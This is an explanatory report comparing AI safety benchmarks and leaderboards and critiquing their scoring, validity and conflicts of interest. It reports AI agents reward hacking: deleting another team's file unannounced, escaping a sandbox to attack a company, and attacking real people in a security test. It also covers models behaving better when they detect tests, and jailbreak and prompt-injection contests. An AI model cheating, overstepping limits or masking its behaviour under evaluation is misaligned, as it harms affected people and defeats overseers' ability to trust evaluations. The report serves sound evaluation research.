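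The company worked with Nvidia, Microsoft and 24 other partners to draw up a taxonomy of risks in five broad areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. The first version of the index covers only parts of two areas. Under cybersecurity it covers help with attacks, and under content it covers self-harm, child safety and weapons of mass destruction. The company plans to add deception, flattery and the leaking of personal data later.

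Artificial Analysis chose these harms because nearly everyone condemns them. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement. This is a sensible place to start, since a developer that scores badly can't reply that it has different values. But the company also describes the harms as having no legitimate use, which is plainly true of child abuse material and less clear for cyberattacks. Security staff routinely attack their own employers' systems to find holes, and they need much of the same knowledge as criminals.

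Several of the partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, make models of their own, so they helped decide which harms matter in a field where they compete. Scale AI, whose benchmark is in the index, is also a partner. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not. None of this shows that anyone skewed the choices in their own favour, and people who build and attack models probably know the risks best.

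**How it computes the score.** The refusal-weighted average that Artificial Analysis uses combines *R*, the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses, and *C*, the percentage of harmless requests that it answers. In its simplest form, such an average is

score = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*C*,

where *w* is the weight on refusals and is greater than one half.

A model that refuses everything has *R* = 100 and *C* = 0, so under this formula it scores 100*w*. That is less than the 100 it would get if only refusals counted, but more than 50 whenever *w* is above 0.5. With a weight of 0.6, the model that refuses everything gets 60, and one that answers everything gets 40. A third model that refuses half of the harmful requests and answers 70% of the harmless ones gets 58, so it ranks below the model that refuses everything, even though that model is of no use to anyone.

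No developer would sell a model that refuses everything, so the formula matters more for real models that are very cautious. At a weight of 0.6, a developer can give up nearly 1.5 points of helpfulness for each extra point of refusals before the score falls. A publisher that wants to penalize extreme caution more heavily could use a weighted harmonic mean, which drops to zero when either rate does. Reporting the two rates side by side also solves much of the problem, because buyers can see what produced a model's score.

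In this index, only proprietary models can benefit from safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. Suppose a proprietary model refuses 80 out of 100 harmful requests and its developer's classifier blocks 18 of the other 20. The model's refusal rate in the index is then 98%. An open-weight model that refuses 85 out of 100 without a classifier gets 85%, even though it is more cautious. With an equally good classifier, it would have reached 98.5% and ranked above the proprietary model.

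Whether the comparison is fair depends on the question it is used to answer. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier, so 85% is the right figure for that danger. A hospital that runs the same model behind a good classifier would be better protected than the index suggests. Classifiers can also block harmless requests, which lowers a proprietary model's helpfulness score. Artificial Analysis looks separately at whether a refusal came from the developer's service or from the model, which helps readers tell the two apart.

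*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by FAR.AI, argues that AI companies should report safety results from both before and after they add safeguards. It found that few did. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model, but at least one set was missing for some other leading models. The first set shows how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, and the second shows what an ordinary user can get from it. If every developer published both, an outside index could compare proprietary and open-weight models on equal terms.

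### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched its tracker in the same week as the Artificial Analysis index. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports, one for each model release, and leaves the weighting to readers. It sorts hazards into nine areas. Four are catastrophic, such as biological weapons and loss of control, and five are more general, such as bias and data protection.

The tracker includes some subjects that Artificial Analysis put off as matters of judgement. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% on dark patterns (manipulative tactics).

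Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in developers' training data. A model that had seen the questions could pass without being any safer. But outsiders can't inspect the items for mistakes or bias, so they have to trust the company more than they would with a public benchmark. To make up for this, Gray Swan publishes its methods and the data behind its charts.

Many of the company's attacks come from public competitions. It has run 19 since September 2024, offering prizes for breaking anonymous models. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 people broke any model. Attempts succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). A few hundred skilled attackers can find weaknesses that a fixed list of prompts would miss, and the company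 then adds their best attacks to its regular benchmarks.

**Cheating on ordinary tasks.** The results that drew the most attention were about reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without really doing it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, in which each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent is cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or oversteps a limit it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without telling anybody.

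| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

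Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, but results also vary widely between models from the same company, so a buyer needs the result for the exact version on offer. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, and Google has one model near the top of the table and another at the bottom.

The figures are also less precise than the decimal points imply, which matters when comparing close scores but not when comparing 4% with 50%. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon is barely outside that range and is also uncertain, so the order of those two models could be due to chance.

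The rate also depends on how clear the task's rules are. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to show its chess ability, and it used a chess program in all 20 attempts. After the prompt defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it used the program in none of five attempts.

Cawley (2026) argues in the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that buyers should care if an agent cuts corners in a simulation, because the habit will carry over to work where more is at stake. Some evidence supports this. According to Faisal, Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

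A model that does well on tests for cheating won't necessarily do well on other tests. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. A company whose agent handles emails from strangers might reasonably care more about that result than about cheating, and would then shortlist different models.

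Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers and also publicly grades some of those developers. It says it pays for the public evaluations itself and follows a written conflict-of-interest policy. Self-funding removes the most obvious conflict, since no developer pays for its place in the tracker, but others remain. A firm that hopes to sell services to a developer has a reason not to embarrass it, and the firm may also gain customers if the public results make AI look dangerous.

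The company also has closer ties to two of the developers it tests. It is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Nvidia's Nemotron did very badly in the prompt injection tests and the November contest, so that partnership evidently didn't lead to favorable scores. OpenAI's models came first on cheating. They may well have earned that result, but outsiders can't rerun the test to check because its items are private.

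The tracker also seems to include one of the company's own products. On December 2 it added prompt injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", and Cygnet is the name the company has used for its own protected models. If that version scores far better than plain Nemotron, the tracker will also advertise the company's product, though the result could still be accurate.

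These worries extend beyond one firm. Anthropic and OpenAI are both giving more work to outside evaluators, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. The alternative, relying on developers to test their own models, has a worse conflict of interest.

### Agents that act before they refuse

Refusal is harder to define for an agent, which can send emails or run programs, than for a chatbot that only writes text. Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, faced this problem with its first safety list for agents in December 2026. The company grew out of a research project at Berkeley and is unrelated to the competitions of the same name described above. *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the list in detail.

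Arena selected 735 requests that a model ought to refuse from 180,000 real conversations between people and AI. The requests involved cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models, which acted as agents in a sandbox with no internet connection. Another AI model judged whether the agent had actually helped. Using real requests is a strength because prompts written by experts may not resemble what people who misuse AI type.

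On average, the agents helped in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, did best, helping in 3.6% of runs, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash did worst, helping in 44.2%. The models helped more often with fraud (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%), perhaps because a scam often looks like ordinary writing.

In 29.5% of cases, the agent eventually refused but had already taken some action. A scorer that read only the final message would count all of these as safe. Agents that started by using a tool went on to help in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that started by writing a reply. This doesn't prove that making agents write first would make them safer, because agents inclined to help may be more likely to start with a tool.

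Persistence also pays off for an attacker. The share of requests that a model helped with at least once in five tries averaged 28.8%, almost double the rate for single runs. For M3.1 Flash it rose from 44.2% to 68.3%. If every run had been an independent gamble at 44.2%, the figure would have been

1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵ ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

The real figure is much lower, which suggests that the model refuses some requests almost every time and complies with others fairly easily. So a tester has to run repeated attempts to measure the risk from a determined attacker, because multiplying up the single-attempt rate gives the wrong answer. Arena plans to test proprietary models next. Until then, its list can help someone choose between open-weight models but can't show whether any of them is safer than Claude or GPT.

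## Whether the scores measure trustworthiness

A tester can run a benchmark correctly and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a driving theory test with long, convoluted questions partly measures how well people read, so someone who knows the rules of the road may still fail it.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is named after. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to language models. A model that does well on a safety benchmark with high construct validity is in some sense safe, but a high score on a benchmark with low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

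Psychologists check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure partly by comparing it with other tests. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of other properties. A privacy benchmark should rank models in roughly the same order as other privacy benchmarks do. If it also ranks them in the same order as a maths exam, it may not be measuring privacy.

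Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers define what they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested, as is typical of "harmlessness," a common target for alignment benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers offer evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

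Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, and over a quarter take at least some of their items from data that was easy to get. Using convenient data can skew results in ways that are hard to notice. If a benchmark reuses questions from an exam that forbids calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle harder ones. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks in the sample test alignment, so these percentages describe the field as a whole better than they describe safety tests.

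### Scores that track general ability

A capable model can get a good safety score just because it understands the questions better. Suppose a benchmark asks models to spot the ethical problem in a short story. A model that reads better will score higher, whether or not it behaves more ethically. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting this kind of improvement as progress on safety.

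They look for vulnerable benchmarks in three steps:

1. Collect the scores of *m* models on *b* capability benchmarks in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
2. Find the table's first principal component, PC₁. This is the set of weights (scaled to length 1) that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. Model *i*'s capability score is its weighted total, (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ.
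3. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the capability scores and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, after turning every safety score so that higher means safer.

If there were only two capability benchmarks and they correlated positively, PC₁ would give each a weight of about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would get a capability score of 1.41, and an average model would get 0. Ren and colleagues used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, with subjects ranging from medicine to common sense. PC₁ accounted for 70.8% of the variation between the models, so a single number captured most of the difference in their abilities.

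The table gives some of the correlations.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, scored by an AI judge | 0.787 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 0.621 |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions such as loan approvals | 0.332 |
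| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.285 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to misuse | −0.314 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, so MT-Bench, which developers used as a measure of alignment, looked much like another test of ability. The comparison is a little loose, because a combined score contains less noise than a single benchmark and tends to correlate more strongly with anything related to it. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study also resembled tests of ability. More capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy and jailbreaks.

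Small choices in a benchmark's design can greatly change how its scores correlate with capability. BBQ, the social bias test in HELM Safety, mixes ambiguous questions with others where the text contains the answer. Scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −0.373 with capability. For the others, the correlation was 0.768, presumably because finding an answer in a text is mostly reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind had reported results on these easier questions as a safety metric.

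The choice of formula also affects what a score measures. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose model A is 95% confident in every answer and right 95% of the time, while model B is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, adds a term for accuracy, which is *q*(1 − *q*) for a model that is right with probability *q*. A therefore scores 0.0475 and B scores 0.24, so A looks about five times better. Among the chat models, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.201.

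A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. More capable models may make fewer dangerous mistakes, and a hospital would want that benefit whatever its cause. But a high score on such a benchmark doesn't show that the developer did anything for safety beyond building a stronger model. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

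The models in the 2024 study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now old, so its figures are best treated as historical. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran a newer check on safety benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. It measured ability with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

In R-Judge, one of the safety benchmarks, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each one is unsafe. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages their success on unsafe and harmless records, had a correlation of 0.71 with their MMLU scores. Their specificity, the share of harmless records they recognised as harmless, had a correlation of only 0.16. Both measures are calculated from the same answers, so whether R-Judge seems to measure only capability depends on which one the publisher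 reports.

The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. Wang and colleagues found that specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85 across the first nine models they tested, but at only 0.16 across 20. A separate test gave models the chance to blackmail someone or leak information in a fictional scenario. More capable models tended to behave worse among the original 21 (a correlation of −0.44), but the correlation was only −0.16 in an enlarged group of 40, with an uncertainty range that included the earlier figure. So a publisher can't rely for years on a single check of a benchmark for safetywashing.

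However, models from different developers with similar MMLU and GPQA scores had different safety scores, so a safety ranking can measure something other than ability.

### Scores that depend on the scorer

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) analyzes the components of five benchmarks: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. The benchmarks ought to agree, because they all take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers. Each has a set of prompts and a scorer, meaning the AI judge together with its instructions, examples, scale and pass mark.

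Normally each scorer judges only answers to its own benchmark's prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested all 25 combinations of five scorers and five prompt sets on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers judged that same answer, so differences in the model's behaviour couldn't explain disagreements between scorers.

The ForbiddenQuestions prompts are the most striking case.

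| Scorer | What makes an answer unsafe | Share of answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It answers the question to some degree | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | It doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | 45% |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | It seriously violates a usage policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | 12% |

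Suppose someone asks how criminals use data breaches to find people's addresses, and the model explains in general terms how stolen records get traded. A scorer that counts any real answer as unsafe will fail the model, while one that counts only usable instructions as unsafe will pass it. Neither rule is obviously wrong, but the same model could be rated 97% unsafe under the first and 12% unsafe under the second.

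Across all combinations of scorer and prompt set, changing the scorer usually changed the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation of the unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points across scorers with the prompts fixed, and 9.9 points across prompt sets with the scorer fixed. The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this result only suggestive because their sample was small. They swapped the whole scorer at once, so they also can't say whether the judge, the instructions or the pass mark was responsible.

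Some of the judges are weak by current standards. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer relies on ChatGLM2-6B, a small and old model, and fails nearly everything, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they compared the models' ranks. A newer judge would probably do better, but even modern judges need a rule for what counts as harm. Style can also skew their judgments. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite an experiment in which opening an answer with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

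The choice of scorer affects the models' ranking as well as their scores. WiroAI-Finance, a model adapted for financial work, moved across nine of the 13 places depending on the combination of prompts and scorer. Two other specialised models, one medical and one financial, each moved across six. Banks and hospitals might well consider models like these, and they could get nearly any verdict they wanted by choosing the benchmark.

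Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked convergent and discriminant validity for ten categories of harm, and found that different benchmarks ranked models similarly for some harms but not for others. For each category, they calculated how closely different benchmarks' rankings of the models matched. They then compared this with how closely a single benchmark's ranking for that category matched its rankings for other categories.

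| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

If a benchmark specifically measures willingness to help with fraud, the number in the middle column should be higher. It is higher for fraud, adult content and two other categories, but never by more than 0.03. A model's rank on one fraud test therefore predicts its rank on tests of quite different harms nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another fraud test. These benchmarks may mostly measure a general willingness to go along with bad requests, which is worth measuring but doesn't support separate rankings for each harm.

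For privacy, political campaigning and hate, the choice of benchmark matters more than the subject. People disagree about where harm begins in these areas, and the scorers seem to have set different thresholds. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by name, so some of the disagreement may come from prompts about different things under the same heading. That explanation would not help a buyer, who sees only the heading. Privacy is on all five major lists of criteria, so it is a little disappointing that tests of it agree so poorly.

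### High scores for an empty strategy

A good metric should give a low score to a model that pays no attention to the question. R-Judge's main metric doesn't. The version that Wang and colleagues used has 571 records, of which 301 are unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged records that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags):

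F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Now take a program that says "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It flags every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. It also flags every harmless record, so its precision is just *p*, the share of all records that are unsafe. Substituting these values gives

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

In R-Judge, *p* is 301/571, or 0.527, so the program scores 1.054/1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could tell unsafe records from harmless ones to some extent.

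OpenAI's o3-mini barely beat the program, with an F1 score of 0.702. It recognised 97% of the harmless records, more than any other model, but its balanced accuracy of 0.76 implies that it caught only about 55% of the unsafe ones, which greatly lowered its F1 score. Although the two have almost equal F1 scores, a company that wanted an automatic monitor for its agents might prefer o3-mini, since staff would soon ignore a program that raises the alarm every time.

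The program's score also depends on the share of records that are unsafe. It would get 0.947 if 90% were unsafe and 0.182 if 10% were. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5 whatever the share.

Statisticians have known about this property of F1 for years, and there are reasons to use it anyway. F1 takes some account of false alarms, because they lower precision, and in some jobs missing a danger is far worse than raising a false alarm. But a ranking that uses F1 should at least include the score of the always-unsafe program next to the models' scores. Leaderboards that average refusals and helpful answers could likewise include the score of a model that refuses everything.

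AgentHarm, another benchmark in the audit, has a related weakness. It gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score, but it may have refused the tasks or just been bad at them. The difference matters to a buyer because, if the model was willing but incapable, a later version could be just as willing and more capable.

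Wang and colleagues had complete results for 18 models on R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent, which tests whether agents obey hidden instructions (indirect prompt injection). The table shows five of the 18 models, with each model's rank in brackets. All three scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | R-Judge (specificity) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (joint 6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
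| Amazon Nova Lite | 0.94 (2nd) | 0.88 (5th) | 0.76 (5th) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.28 (16th) | 0.31 (18th) | 0.39 (14th) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |

A different model ranks first on each of the three benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B ranks first of 18 models on AgentHarm, but last on R-Judge and second to last on InjecAgent. A company could cite the AgentHarm result to advertise it as the safest of the 18, but this would badly mislead anyone who cared about the other two benchmarks.

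### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, puts that in doubt. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical paper behind that report, concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

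A high rate of test awareness is a reason to doubt a model's score, but it doesn't show that the score is wrong, or by how much, because a model can identify a situation as a likely test without behaving any differently.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, combined the two main ways to measure test awareness. They searched models' answers and reasoning for mentions of being tested, and they asked models outright to tell tests from real use. In scenarios where a model could sabotage safety research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Those models are about a year older than Mythos 5.2 and faced different tests, so the jump to 96% doesn't measure how fast awareness is growing.

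Counting how often a model mentions that it is being tested can also miss much of its awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. A tester who relied on what the models said would have concluded that awareness was falling.

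More realistic tests are harder for models to recognize, but only up to a point. Souly and colleagues built a close imitation of Anthropic's coding assistant and ran ordinary programming tasks through it. When they asked models to tell these runs from real ones, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, because an invitation to undermine safety research is suspicious however realistic the software looks.

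Souly and colleagues argue that this need not invalidate a test. If the same odd requests also came up in real use, models would presumably be suspicious there too, and the test would still be a fair guide to their behaviour. The argument works for requests that do come up in real use, but it is less reassuring for rare, high-stakes situations that perhaps no model has encountered outside a test.

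The most direct evidence on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). In it, peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. After peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

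This could distort a ranking. If a rival model cheated in 20% of runs whether or not it detected a test, a benchmark that Fable 5.2 detected as a test would rank Fable first, because Fable would cheat in only 7% of runs. But Fable would cheat in 34% of runs for customers whose work didn't look like a test, so the rival would be the better choice for them.

The evidence comes from a single environment and a couple of days of work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also have worked as a hint to behave well, which isn't the same as the model recognizing a test by itself. Still, peralice's wider results are consistent with this evidence. On a benchmark of similar traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. It did cheat on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak graders about as often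 as Opus 5.5 does. The two models had exactly the same cheating rate on Gray Swan's test.

Developers could resolve some of this uncertainty by publishing more. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits, which examine a model's internal states for signs that it thinks it is being tested. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, these signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Correcting the scores requires knowing whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of either.

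A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better in order to pass, or worse because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test. In reruns, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

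Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour, because a safe model and a model that hides its faults from testers can produce the same clean record. Evaluation awareness therefore undermines high rankings more than low ones. A model that never cheats may only be good at recognising tests, whereas a developer can't easily explain away a model that cheats in half of them.

### Exact ranks and coarse bands

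Defenders of benchmarks can reply that tests of different behaviours don't need to agree, and Wang and colleagues accept this about their own results. An agent can refuse harmful tasks and still follow malicious instructions hidden in an email. The disagreement between R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm shows that none of them can replace the others as a measure of safety in general, though it doesn't show that any of them is a bad test.

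Tests of similar behaviours sometimes agree. AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for general ability, scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. The uncertainty is large (from 0.17 to 0.97), but this is the kind of agreement that convergent validity requires.

Claims about trade-offs between tests need the same caution. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm scores and specificity on R-Judge, so models that refused more harmful tasks seemed to be more likely to judge harmless records unsafe. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

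Rankings also tend to be steadier at the ends than in the middle. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest of the 13 models whichever prompts and scorer they used, and two models modified to stop refusing requests stayed among the four least safe. Most of the changes in rank were among the models in between. This steadiness is useful to a buyer who only wants to avoid the worst models, but much less useful to one choosing between two respectable ones.

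It also means that a high rank correlation can be misleading. Suppose two lists of 13 models agree exactly on the top three and the bottom three, but put the seven in the middle in opposite orders. Those seven differ by 6, 4, 2, 0, 2, 4 and 6 places, so Σd² is 112 and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 112) / (13 × 168) ≈ 0.69.

A publisher could describe that as good agreement, although the lists disagree about every pair of models in the middle.

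Coarse bands fit this evidence better than exact ranks. A publisher could run several reasonable scorers and prompt sets, and place one model above another only if it did better under nearly all of them. For Khan and Hadfield-Menell's models, this would probably produce a safe group that includes Gemma 2, an unsafe group with the two modified models, and a large, unordered middle group. WiroAI-Finance might not belong in any band, and the publisher could report that its placement depends on the scorer.

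A list that groups models into bands would disappoint readers who want a winner, but it would be harder to misuse, because a company couldn't advertise fourth place over fifth when the difference came from the choice of judge. Two nearly identical models can still fall on opposite sides of a boundary between bands, so the publisher should mark borderline cases.

Each kind of behaviour also needs its own bands. In the audit, Llama 3.1 8B is at the top of one benchmark and near the bottom of the other two, so an average would put it somewhere in the middle, where no benchmark does. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, goes further and recommends reporting capability, behaviour under attack and company disclosure separately, with no single safety score. It also cites a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated. On a saturated benchmark,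 the whole top group may belong in one band.

More tests and wider bands can deal with disagreement between scorers and with gaps too small to matter, but neither helps if a model recognises all the tests. The model could then get the same undeservedly high rank on each test, and the agreement between tests would look like strong evidence that the rank was deserved. Checking for this would require comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, and developers hold most of the records needed for that comparison.

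## Turning many scores into one order

A publisher with good tests for several criteria still has to combine the results if it wants a single list. Different ways of combining them can put the same models in different orders.

### Weighted sums

The usual method is a weighted sum, as in the earlier example with privacy and robustness:

S = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*,

where *xᵢ* is the score on criterion *i* and the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1. A plain average is the special case of equal weights, and averaging experts' grades for a company works the same way.

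Steinle reprints DecodingTrust's scores for eight models, and the table shows the three strongest models. The models are old, so their scores only illustrate the arithmetic. Higher scores are better on every criterion, so a high toxicity score means that the model produced little toxic text.

| Criterion | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 80.0 | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| Stereotype bias | 97.6 | 87.0 | 77.0 |
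| Adversarial robustness | 51.0 | 56.7 | 64.0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 75.7 | 73.6 | 87.6 |
| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | 55.5 | 81.3 | 77.9 |
| Privacy | 97.4 | 70.1 | 66.1 |
| Machine ethics | 40.6 | 86.4 | 76.6 |
| Fairness | 100.0 | 77.6 | 63.7 |
| Average with equal weights | 74.7 | 72.5 | 69.2 |

(Steinle rounds each equal weight to 13%, which makes 104% in total, so the totals in that paper are slightly higher. The order is the same.)

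Llama-2 ranks first when the eight measures are weighted equally, which gives the three robustness measures 37.5% of the total weight. If the publisher merged those three into one criterion and weighted the resulting six criteria equally, robustness would get 16.7%, and Llama-2's lead over GPT-3.5 would grow from 2.3 points to 6.3.

A bank that expects attacks might want to give robustness more weight instead. In the next table, the three robustness measures share the weight on the left equally, and the other five criteria split the rest.

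| Weight on robustness | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 79.4 | 73.1 | 66.8 |
| 37.5% | 74.7 | 72.5 | 69.2 |
| 50% | 71.9 | 72.1 | 70.7 |
| 60% | 69.7 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| 70% | 67.4 | 71.5 | 73.0 |

Llama-2 ranks first up to a weight of about 49%, GPT-3.5 from there to about 59%, and GPT-4 above that, so the choice of weight alone can put any of the three first. At 60%, GPT-4 leads by only 0.1 points, and at 59% it would be second.

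How much a criterion affects the order depends on how widely the models differ on it, as well as on its official weight. Across the eight models, toxicity scores run from 18 to 80, but adversarial robustness scores run only from 44 to 64. A publisher can correct for this by rescaling each criterion so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100. Rescaling these scores leaves the order of the top three unchanged, with averages of 71, 67 and 64. The drawback is that every model's score then depends on which other models are on the list.

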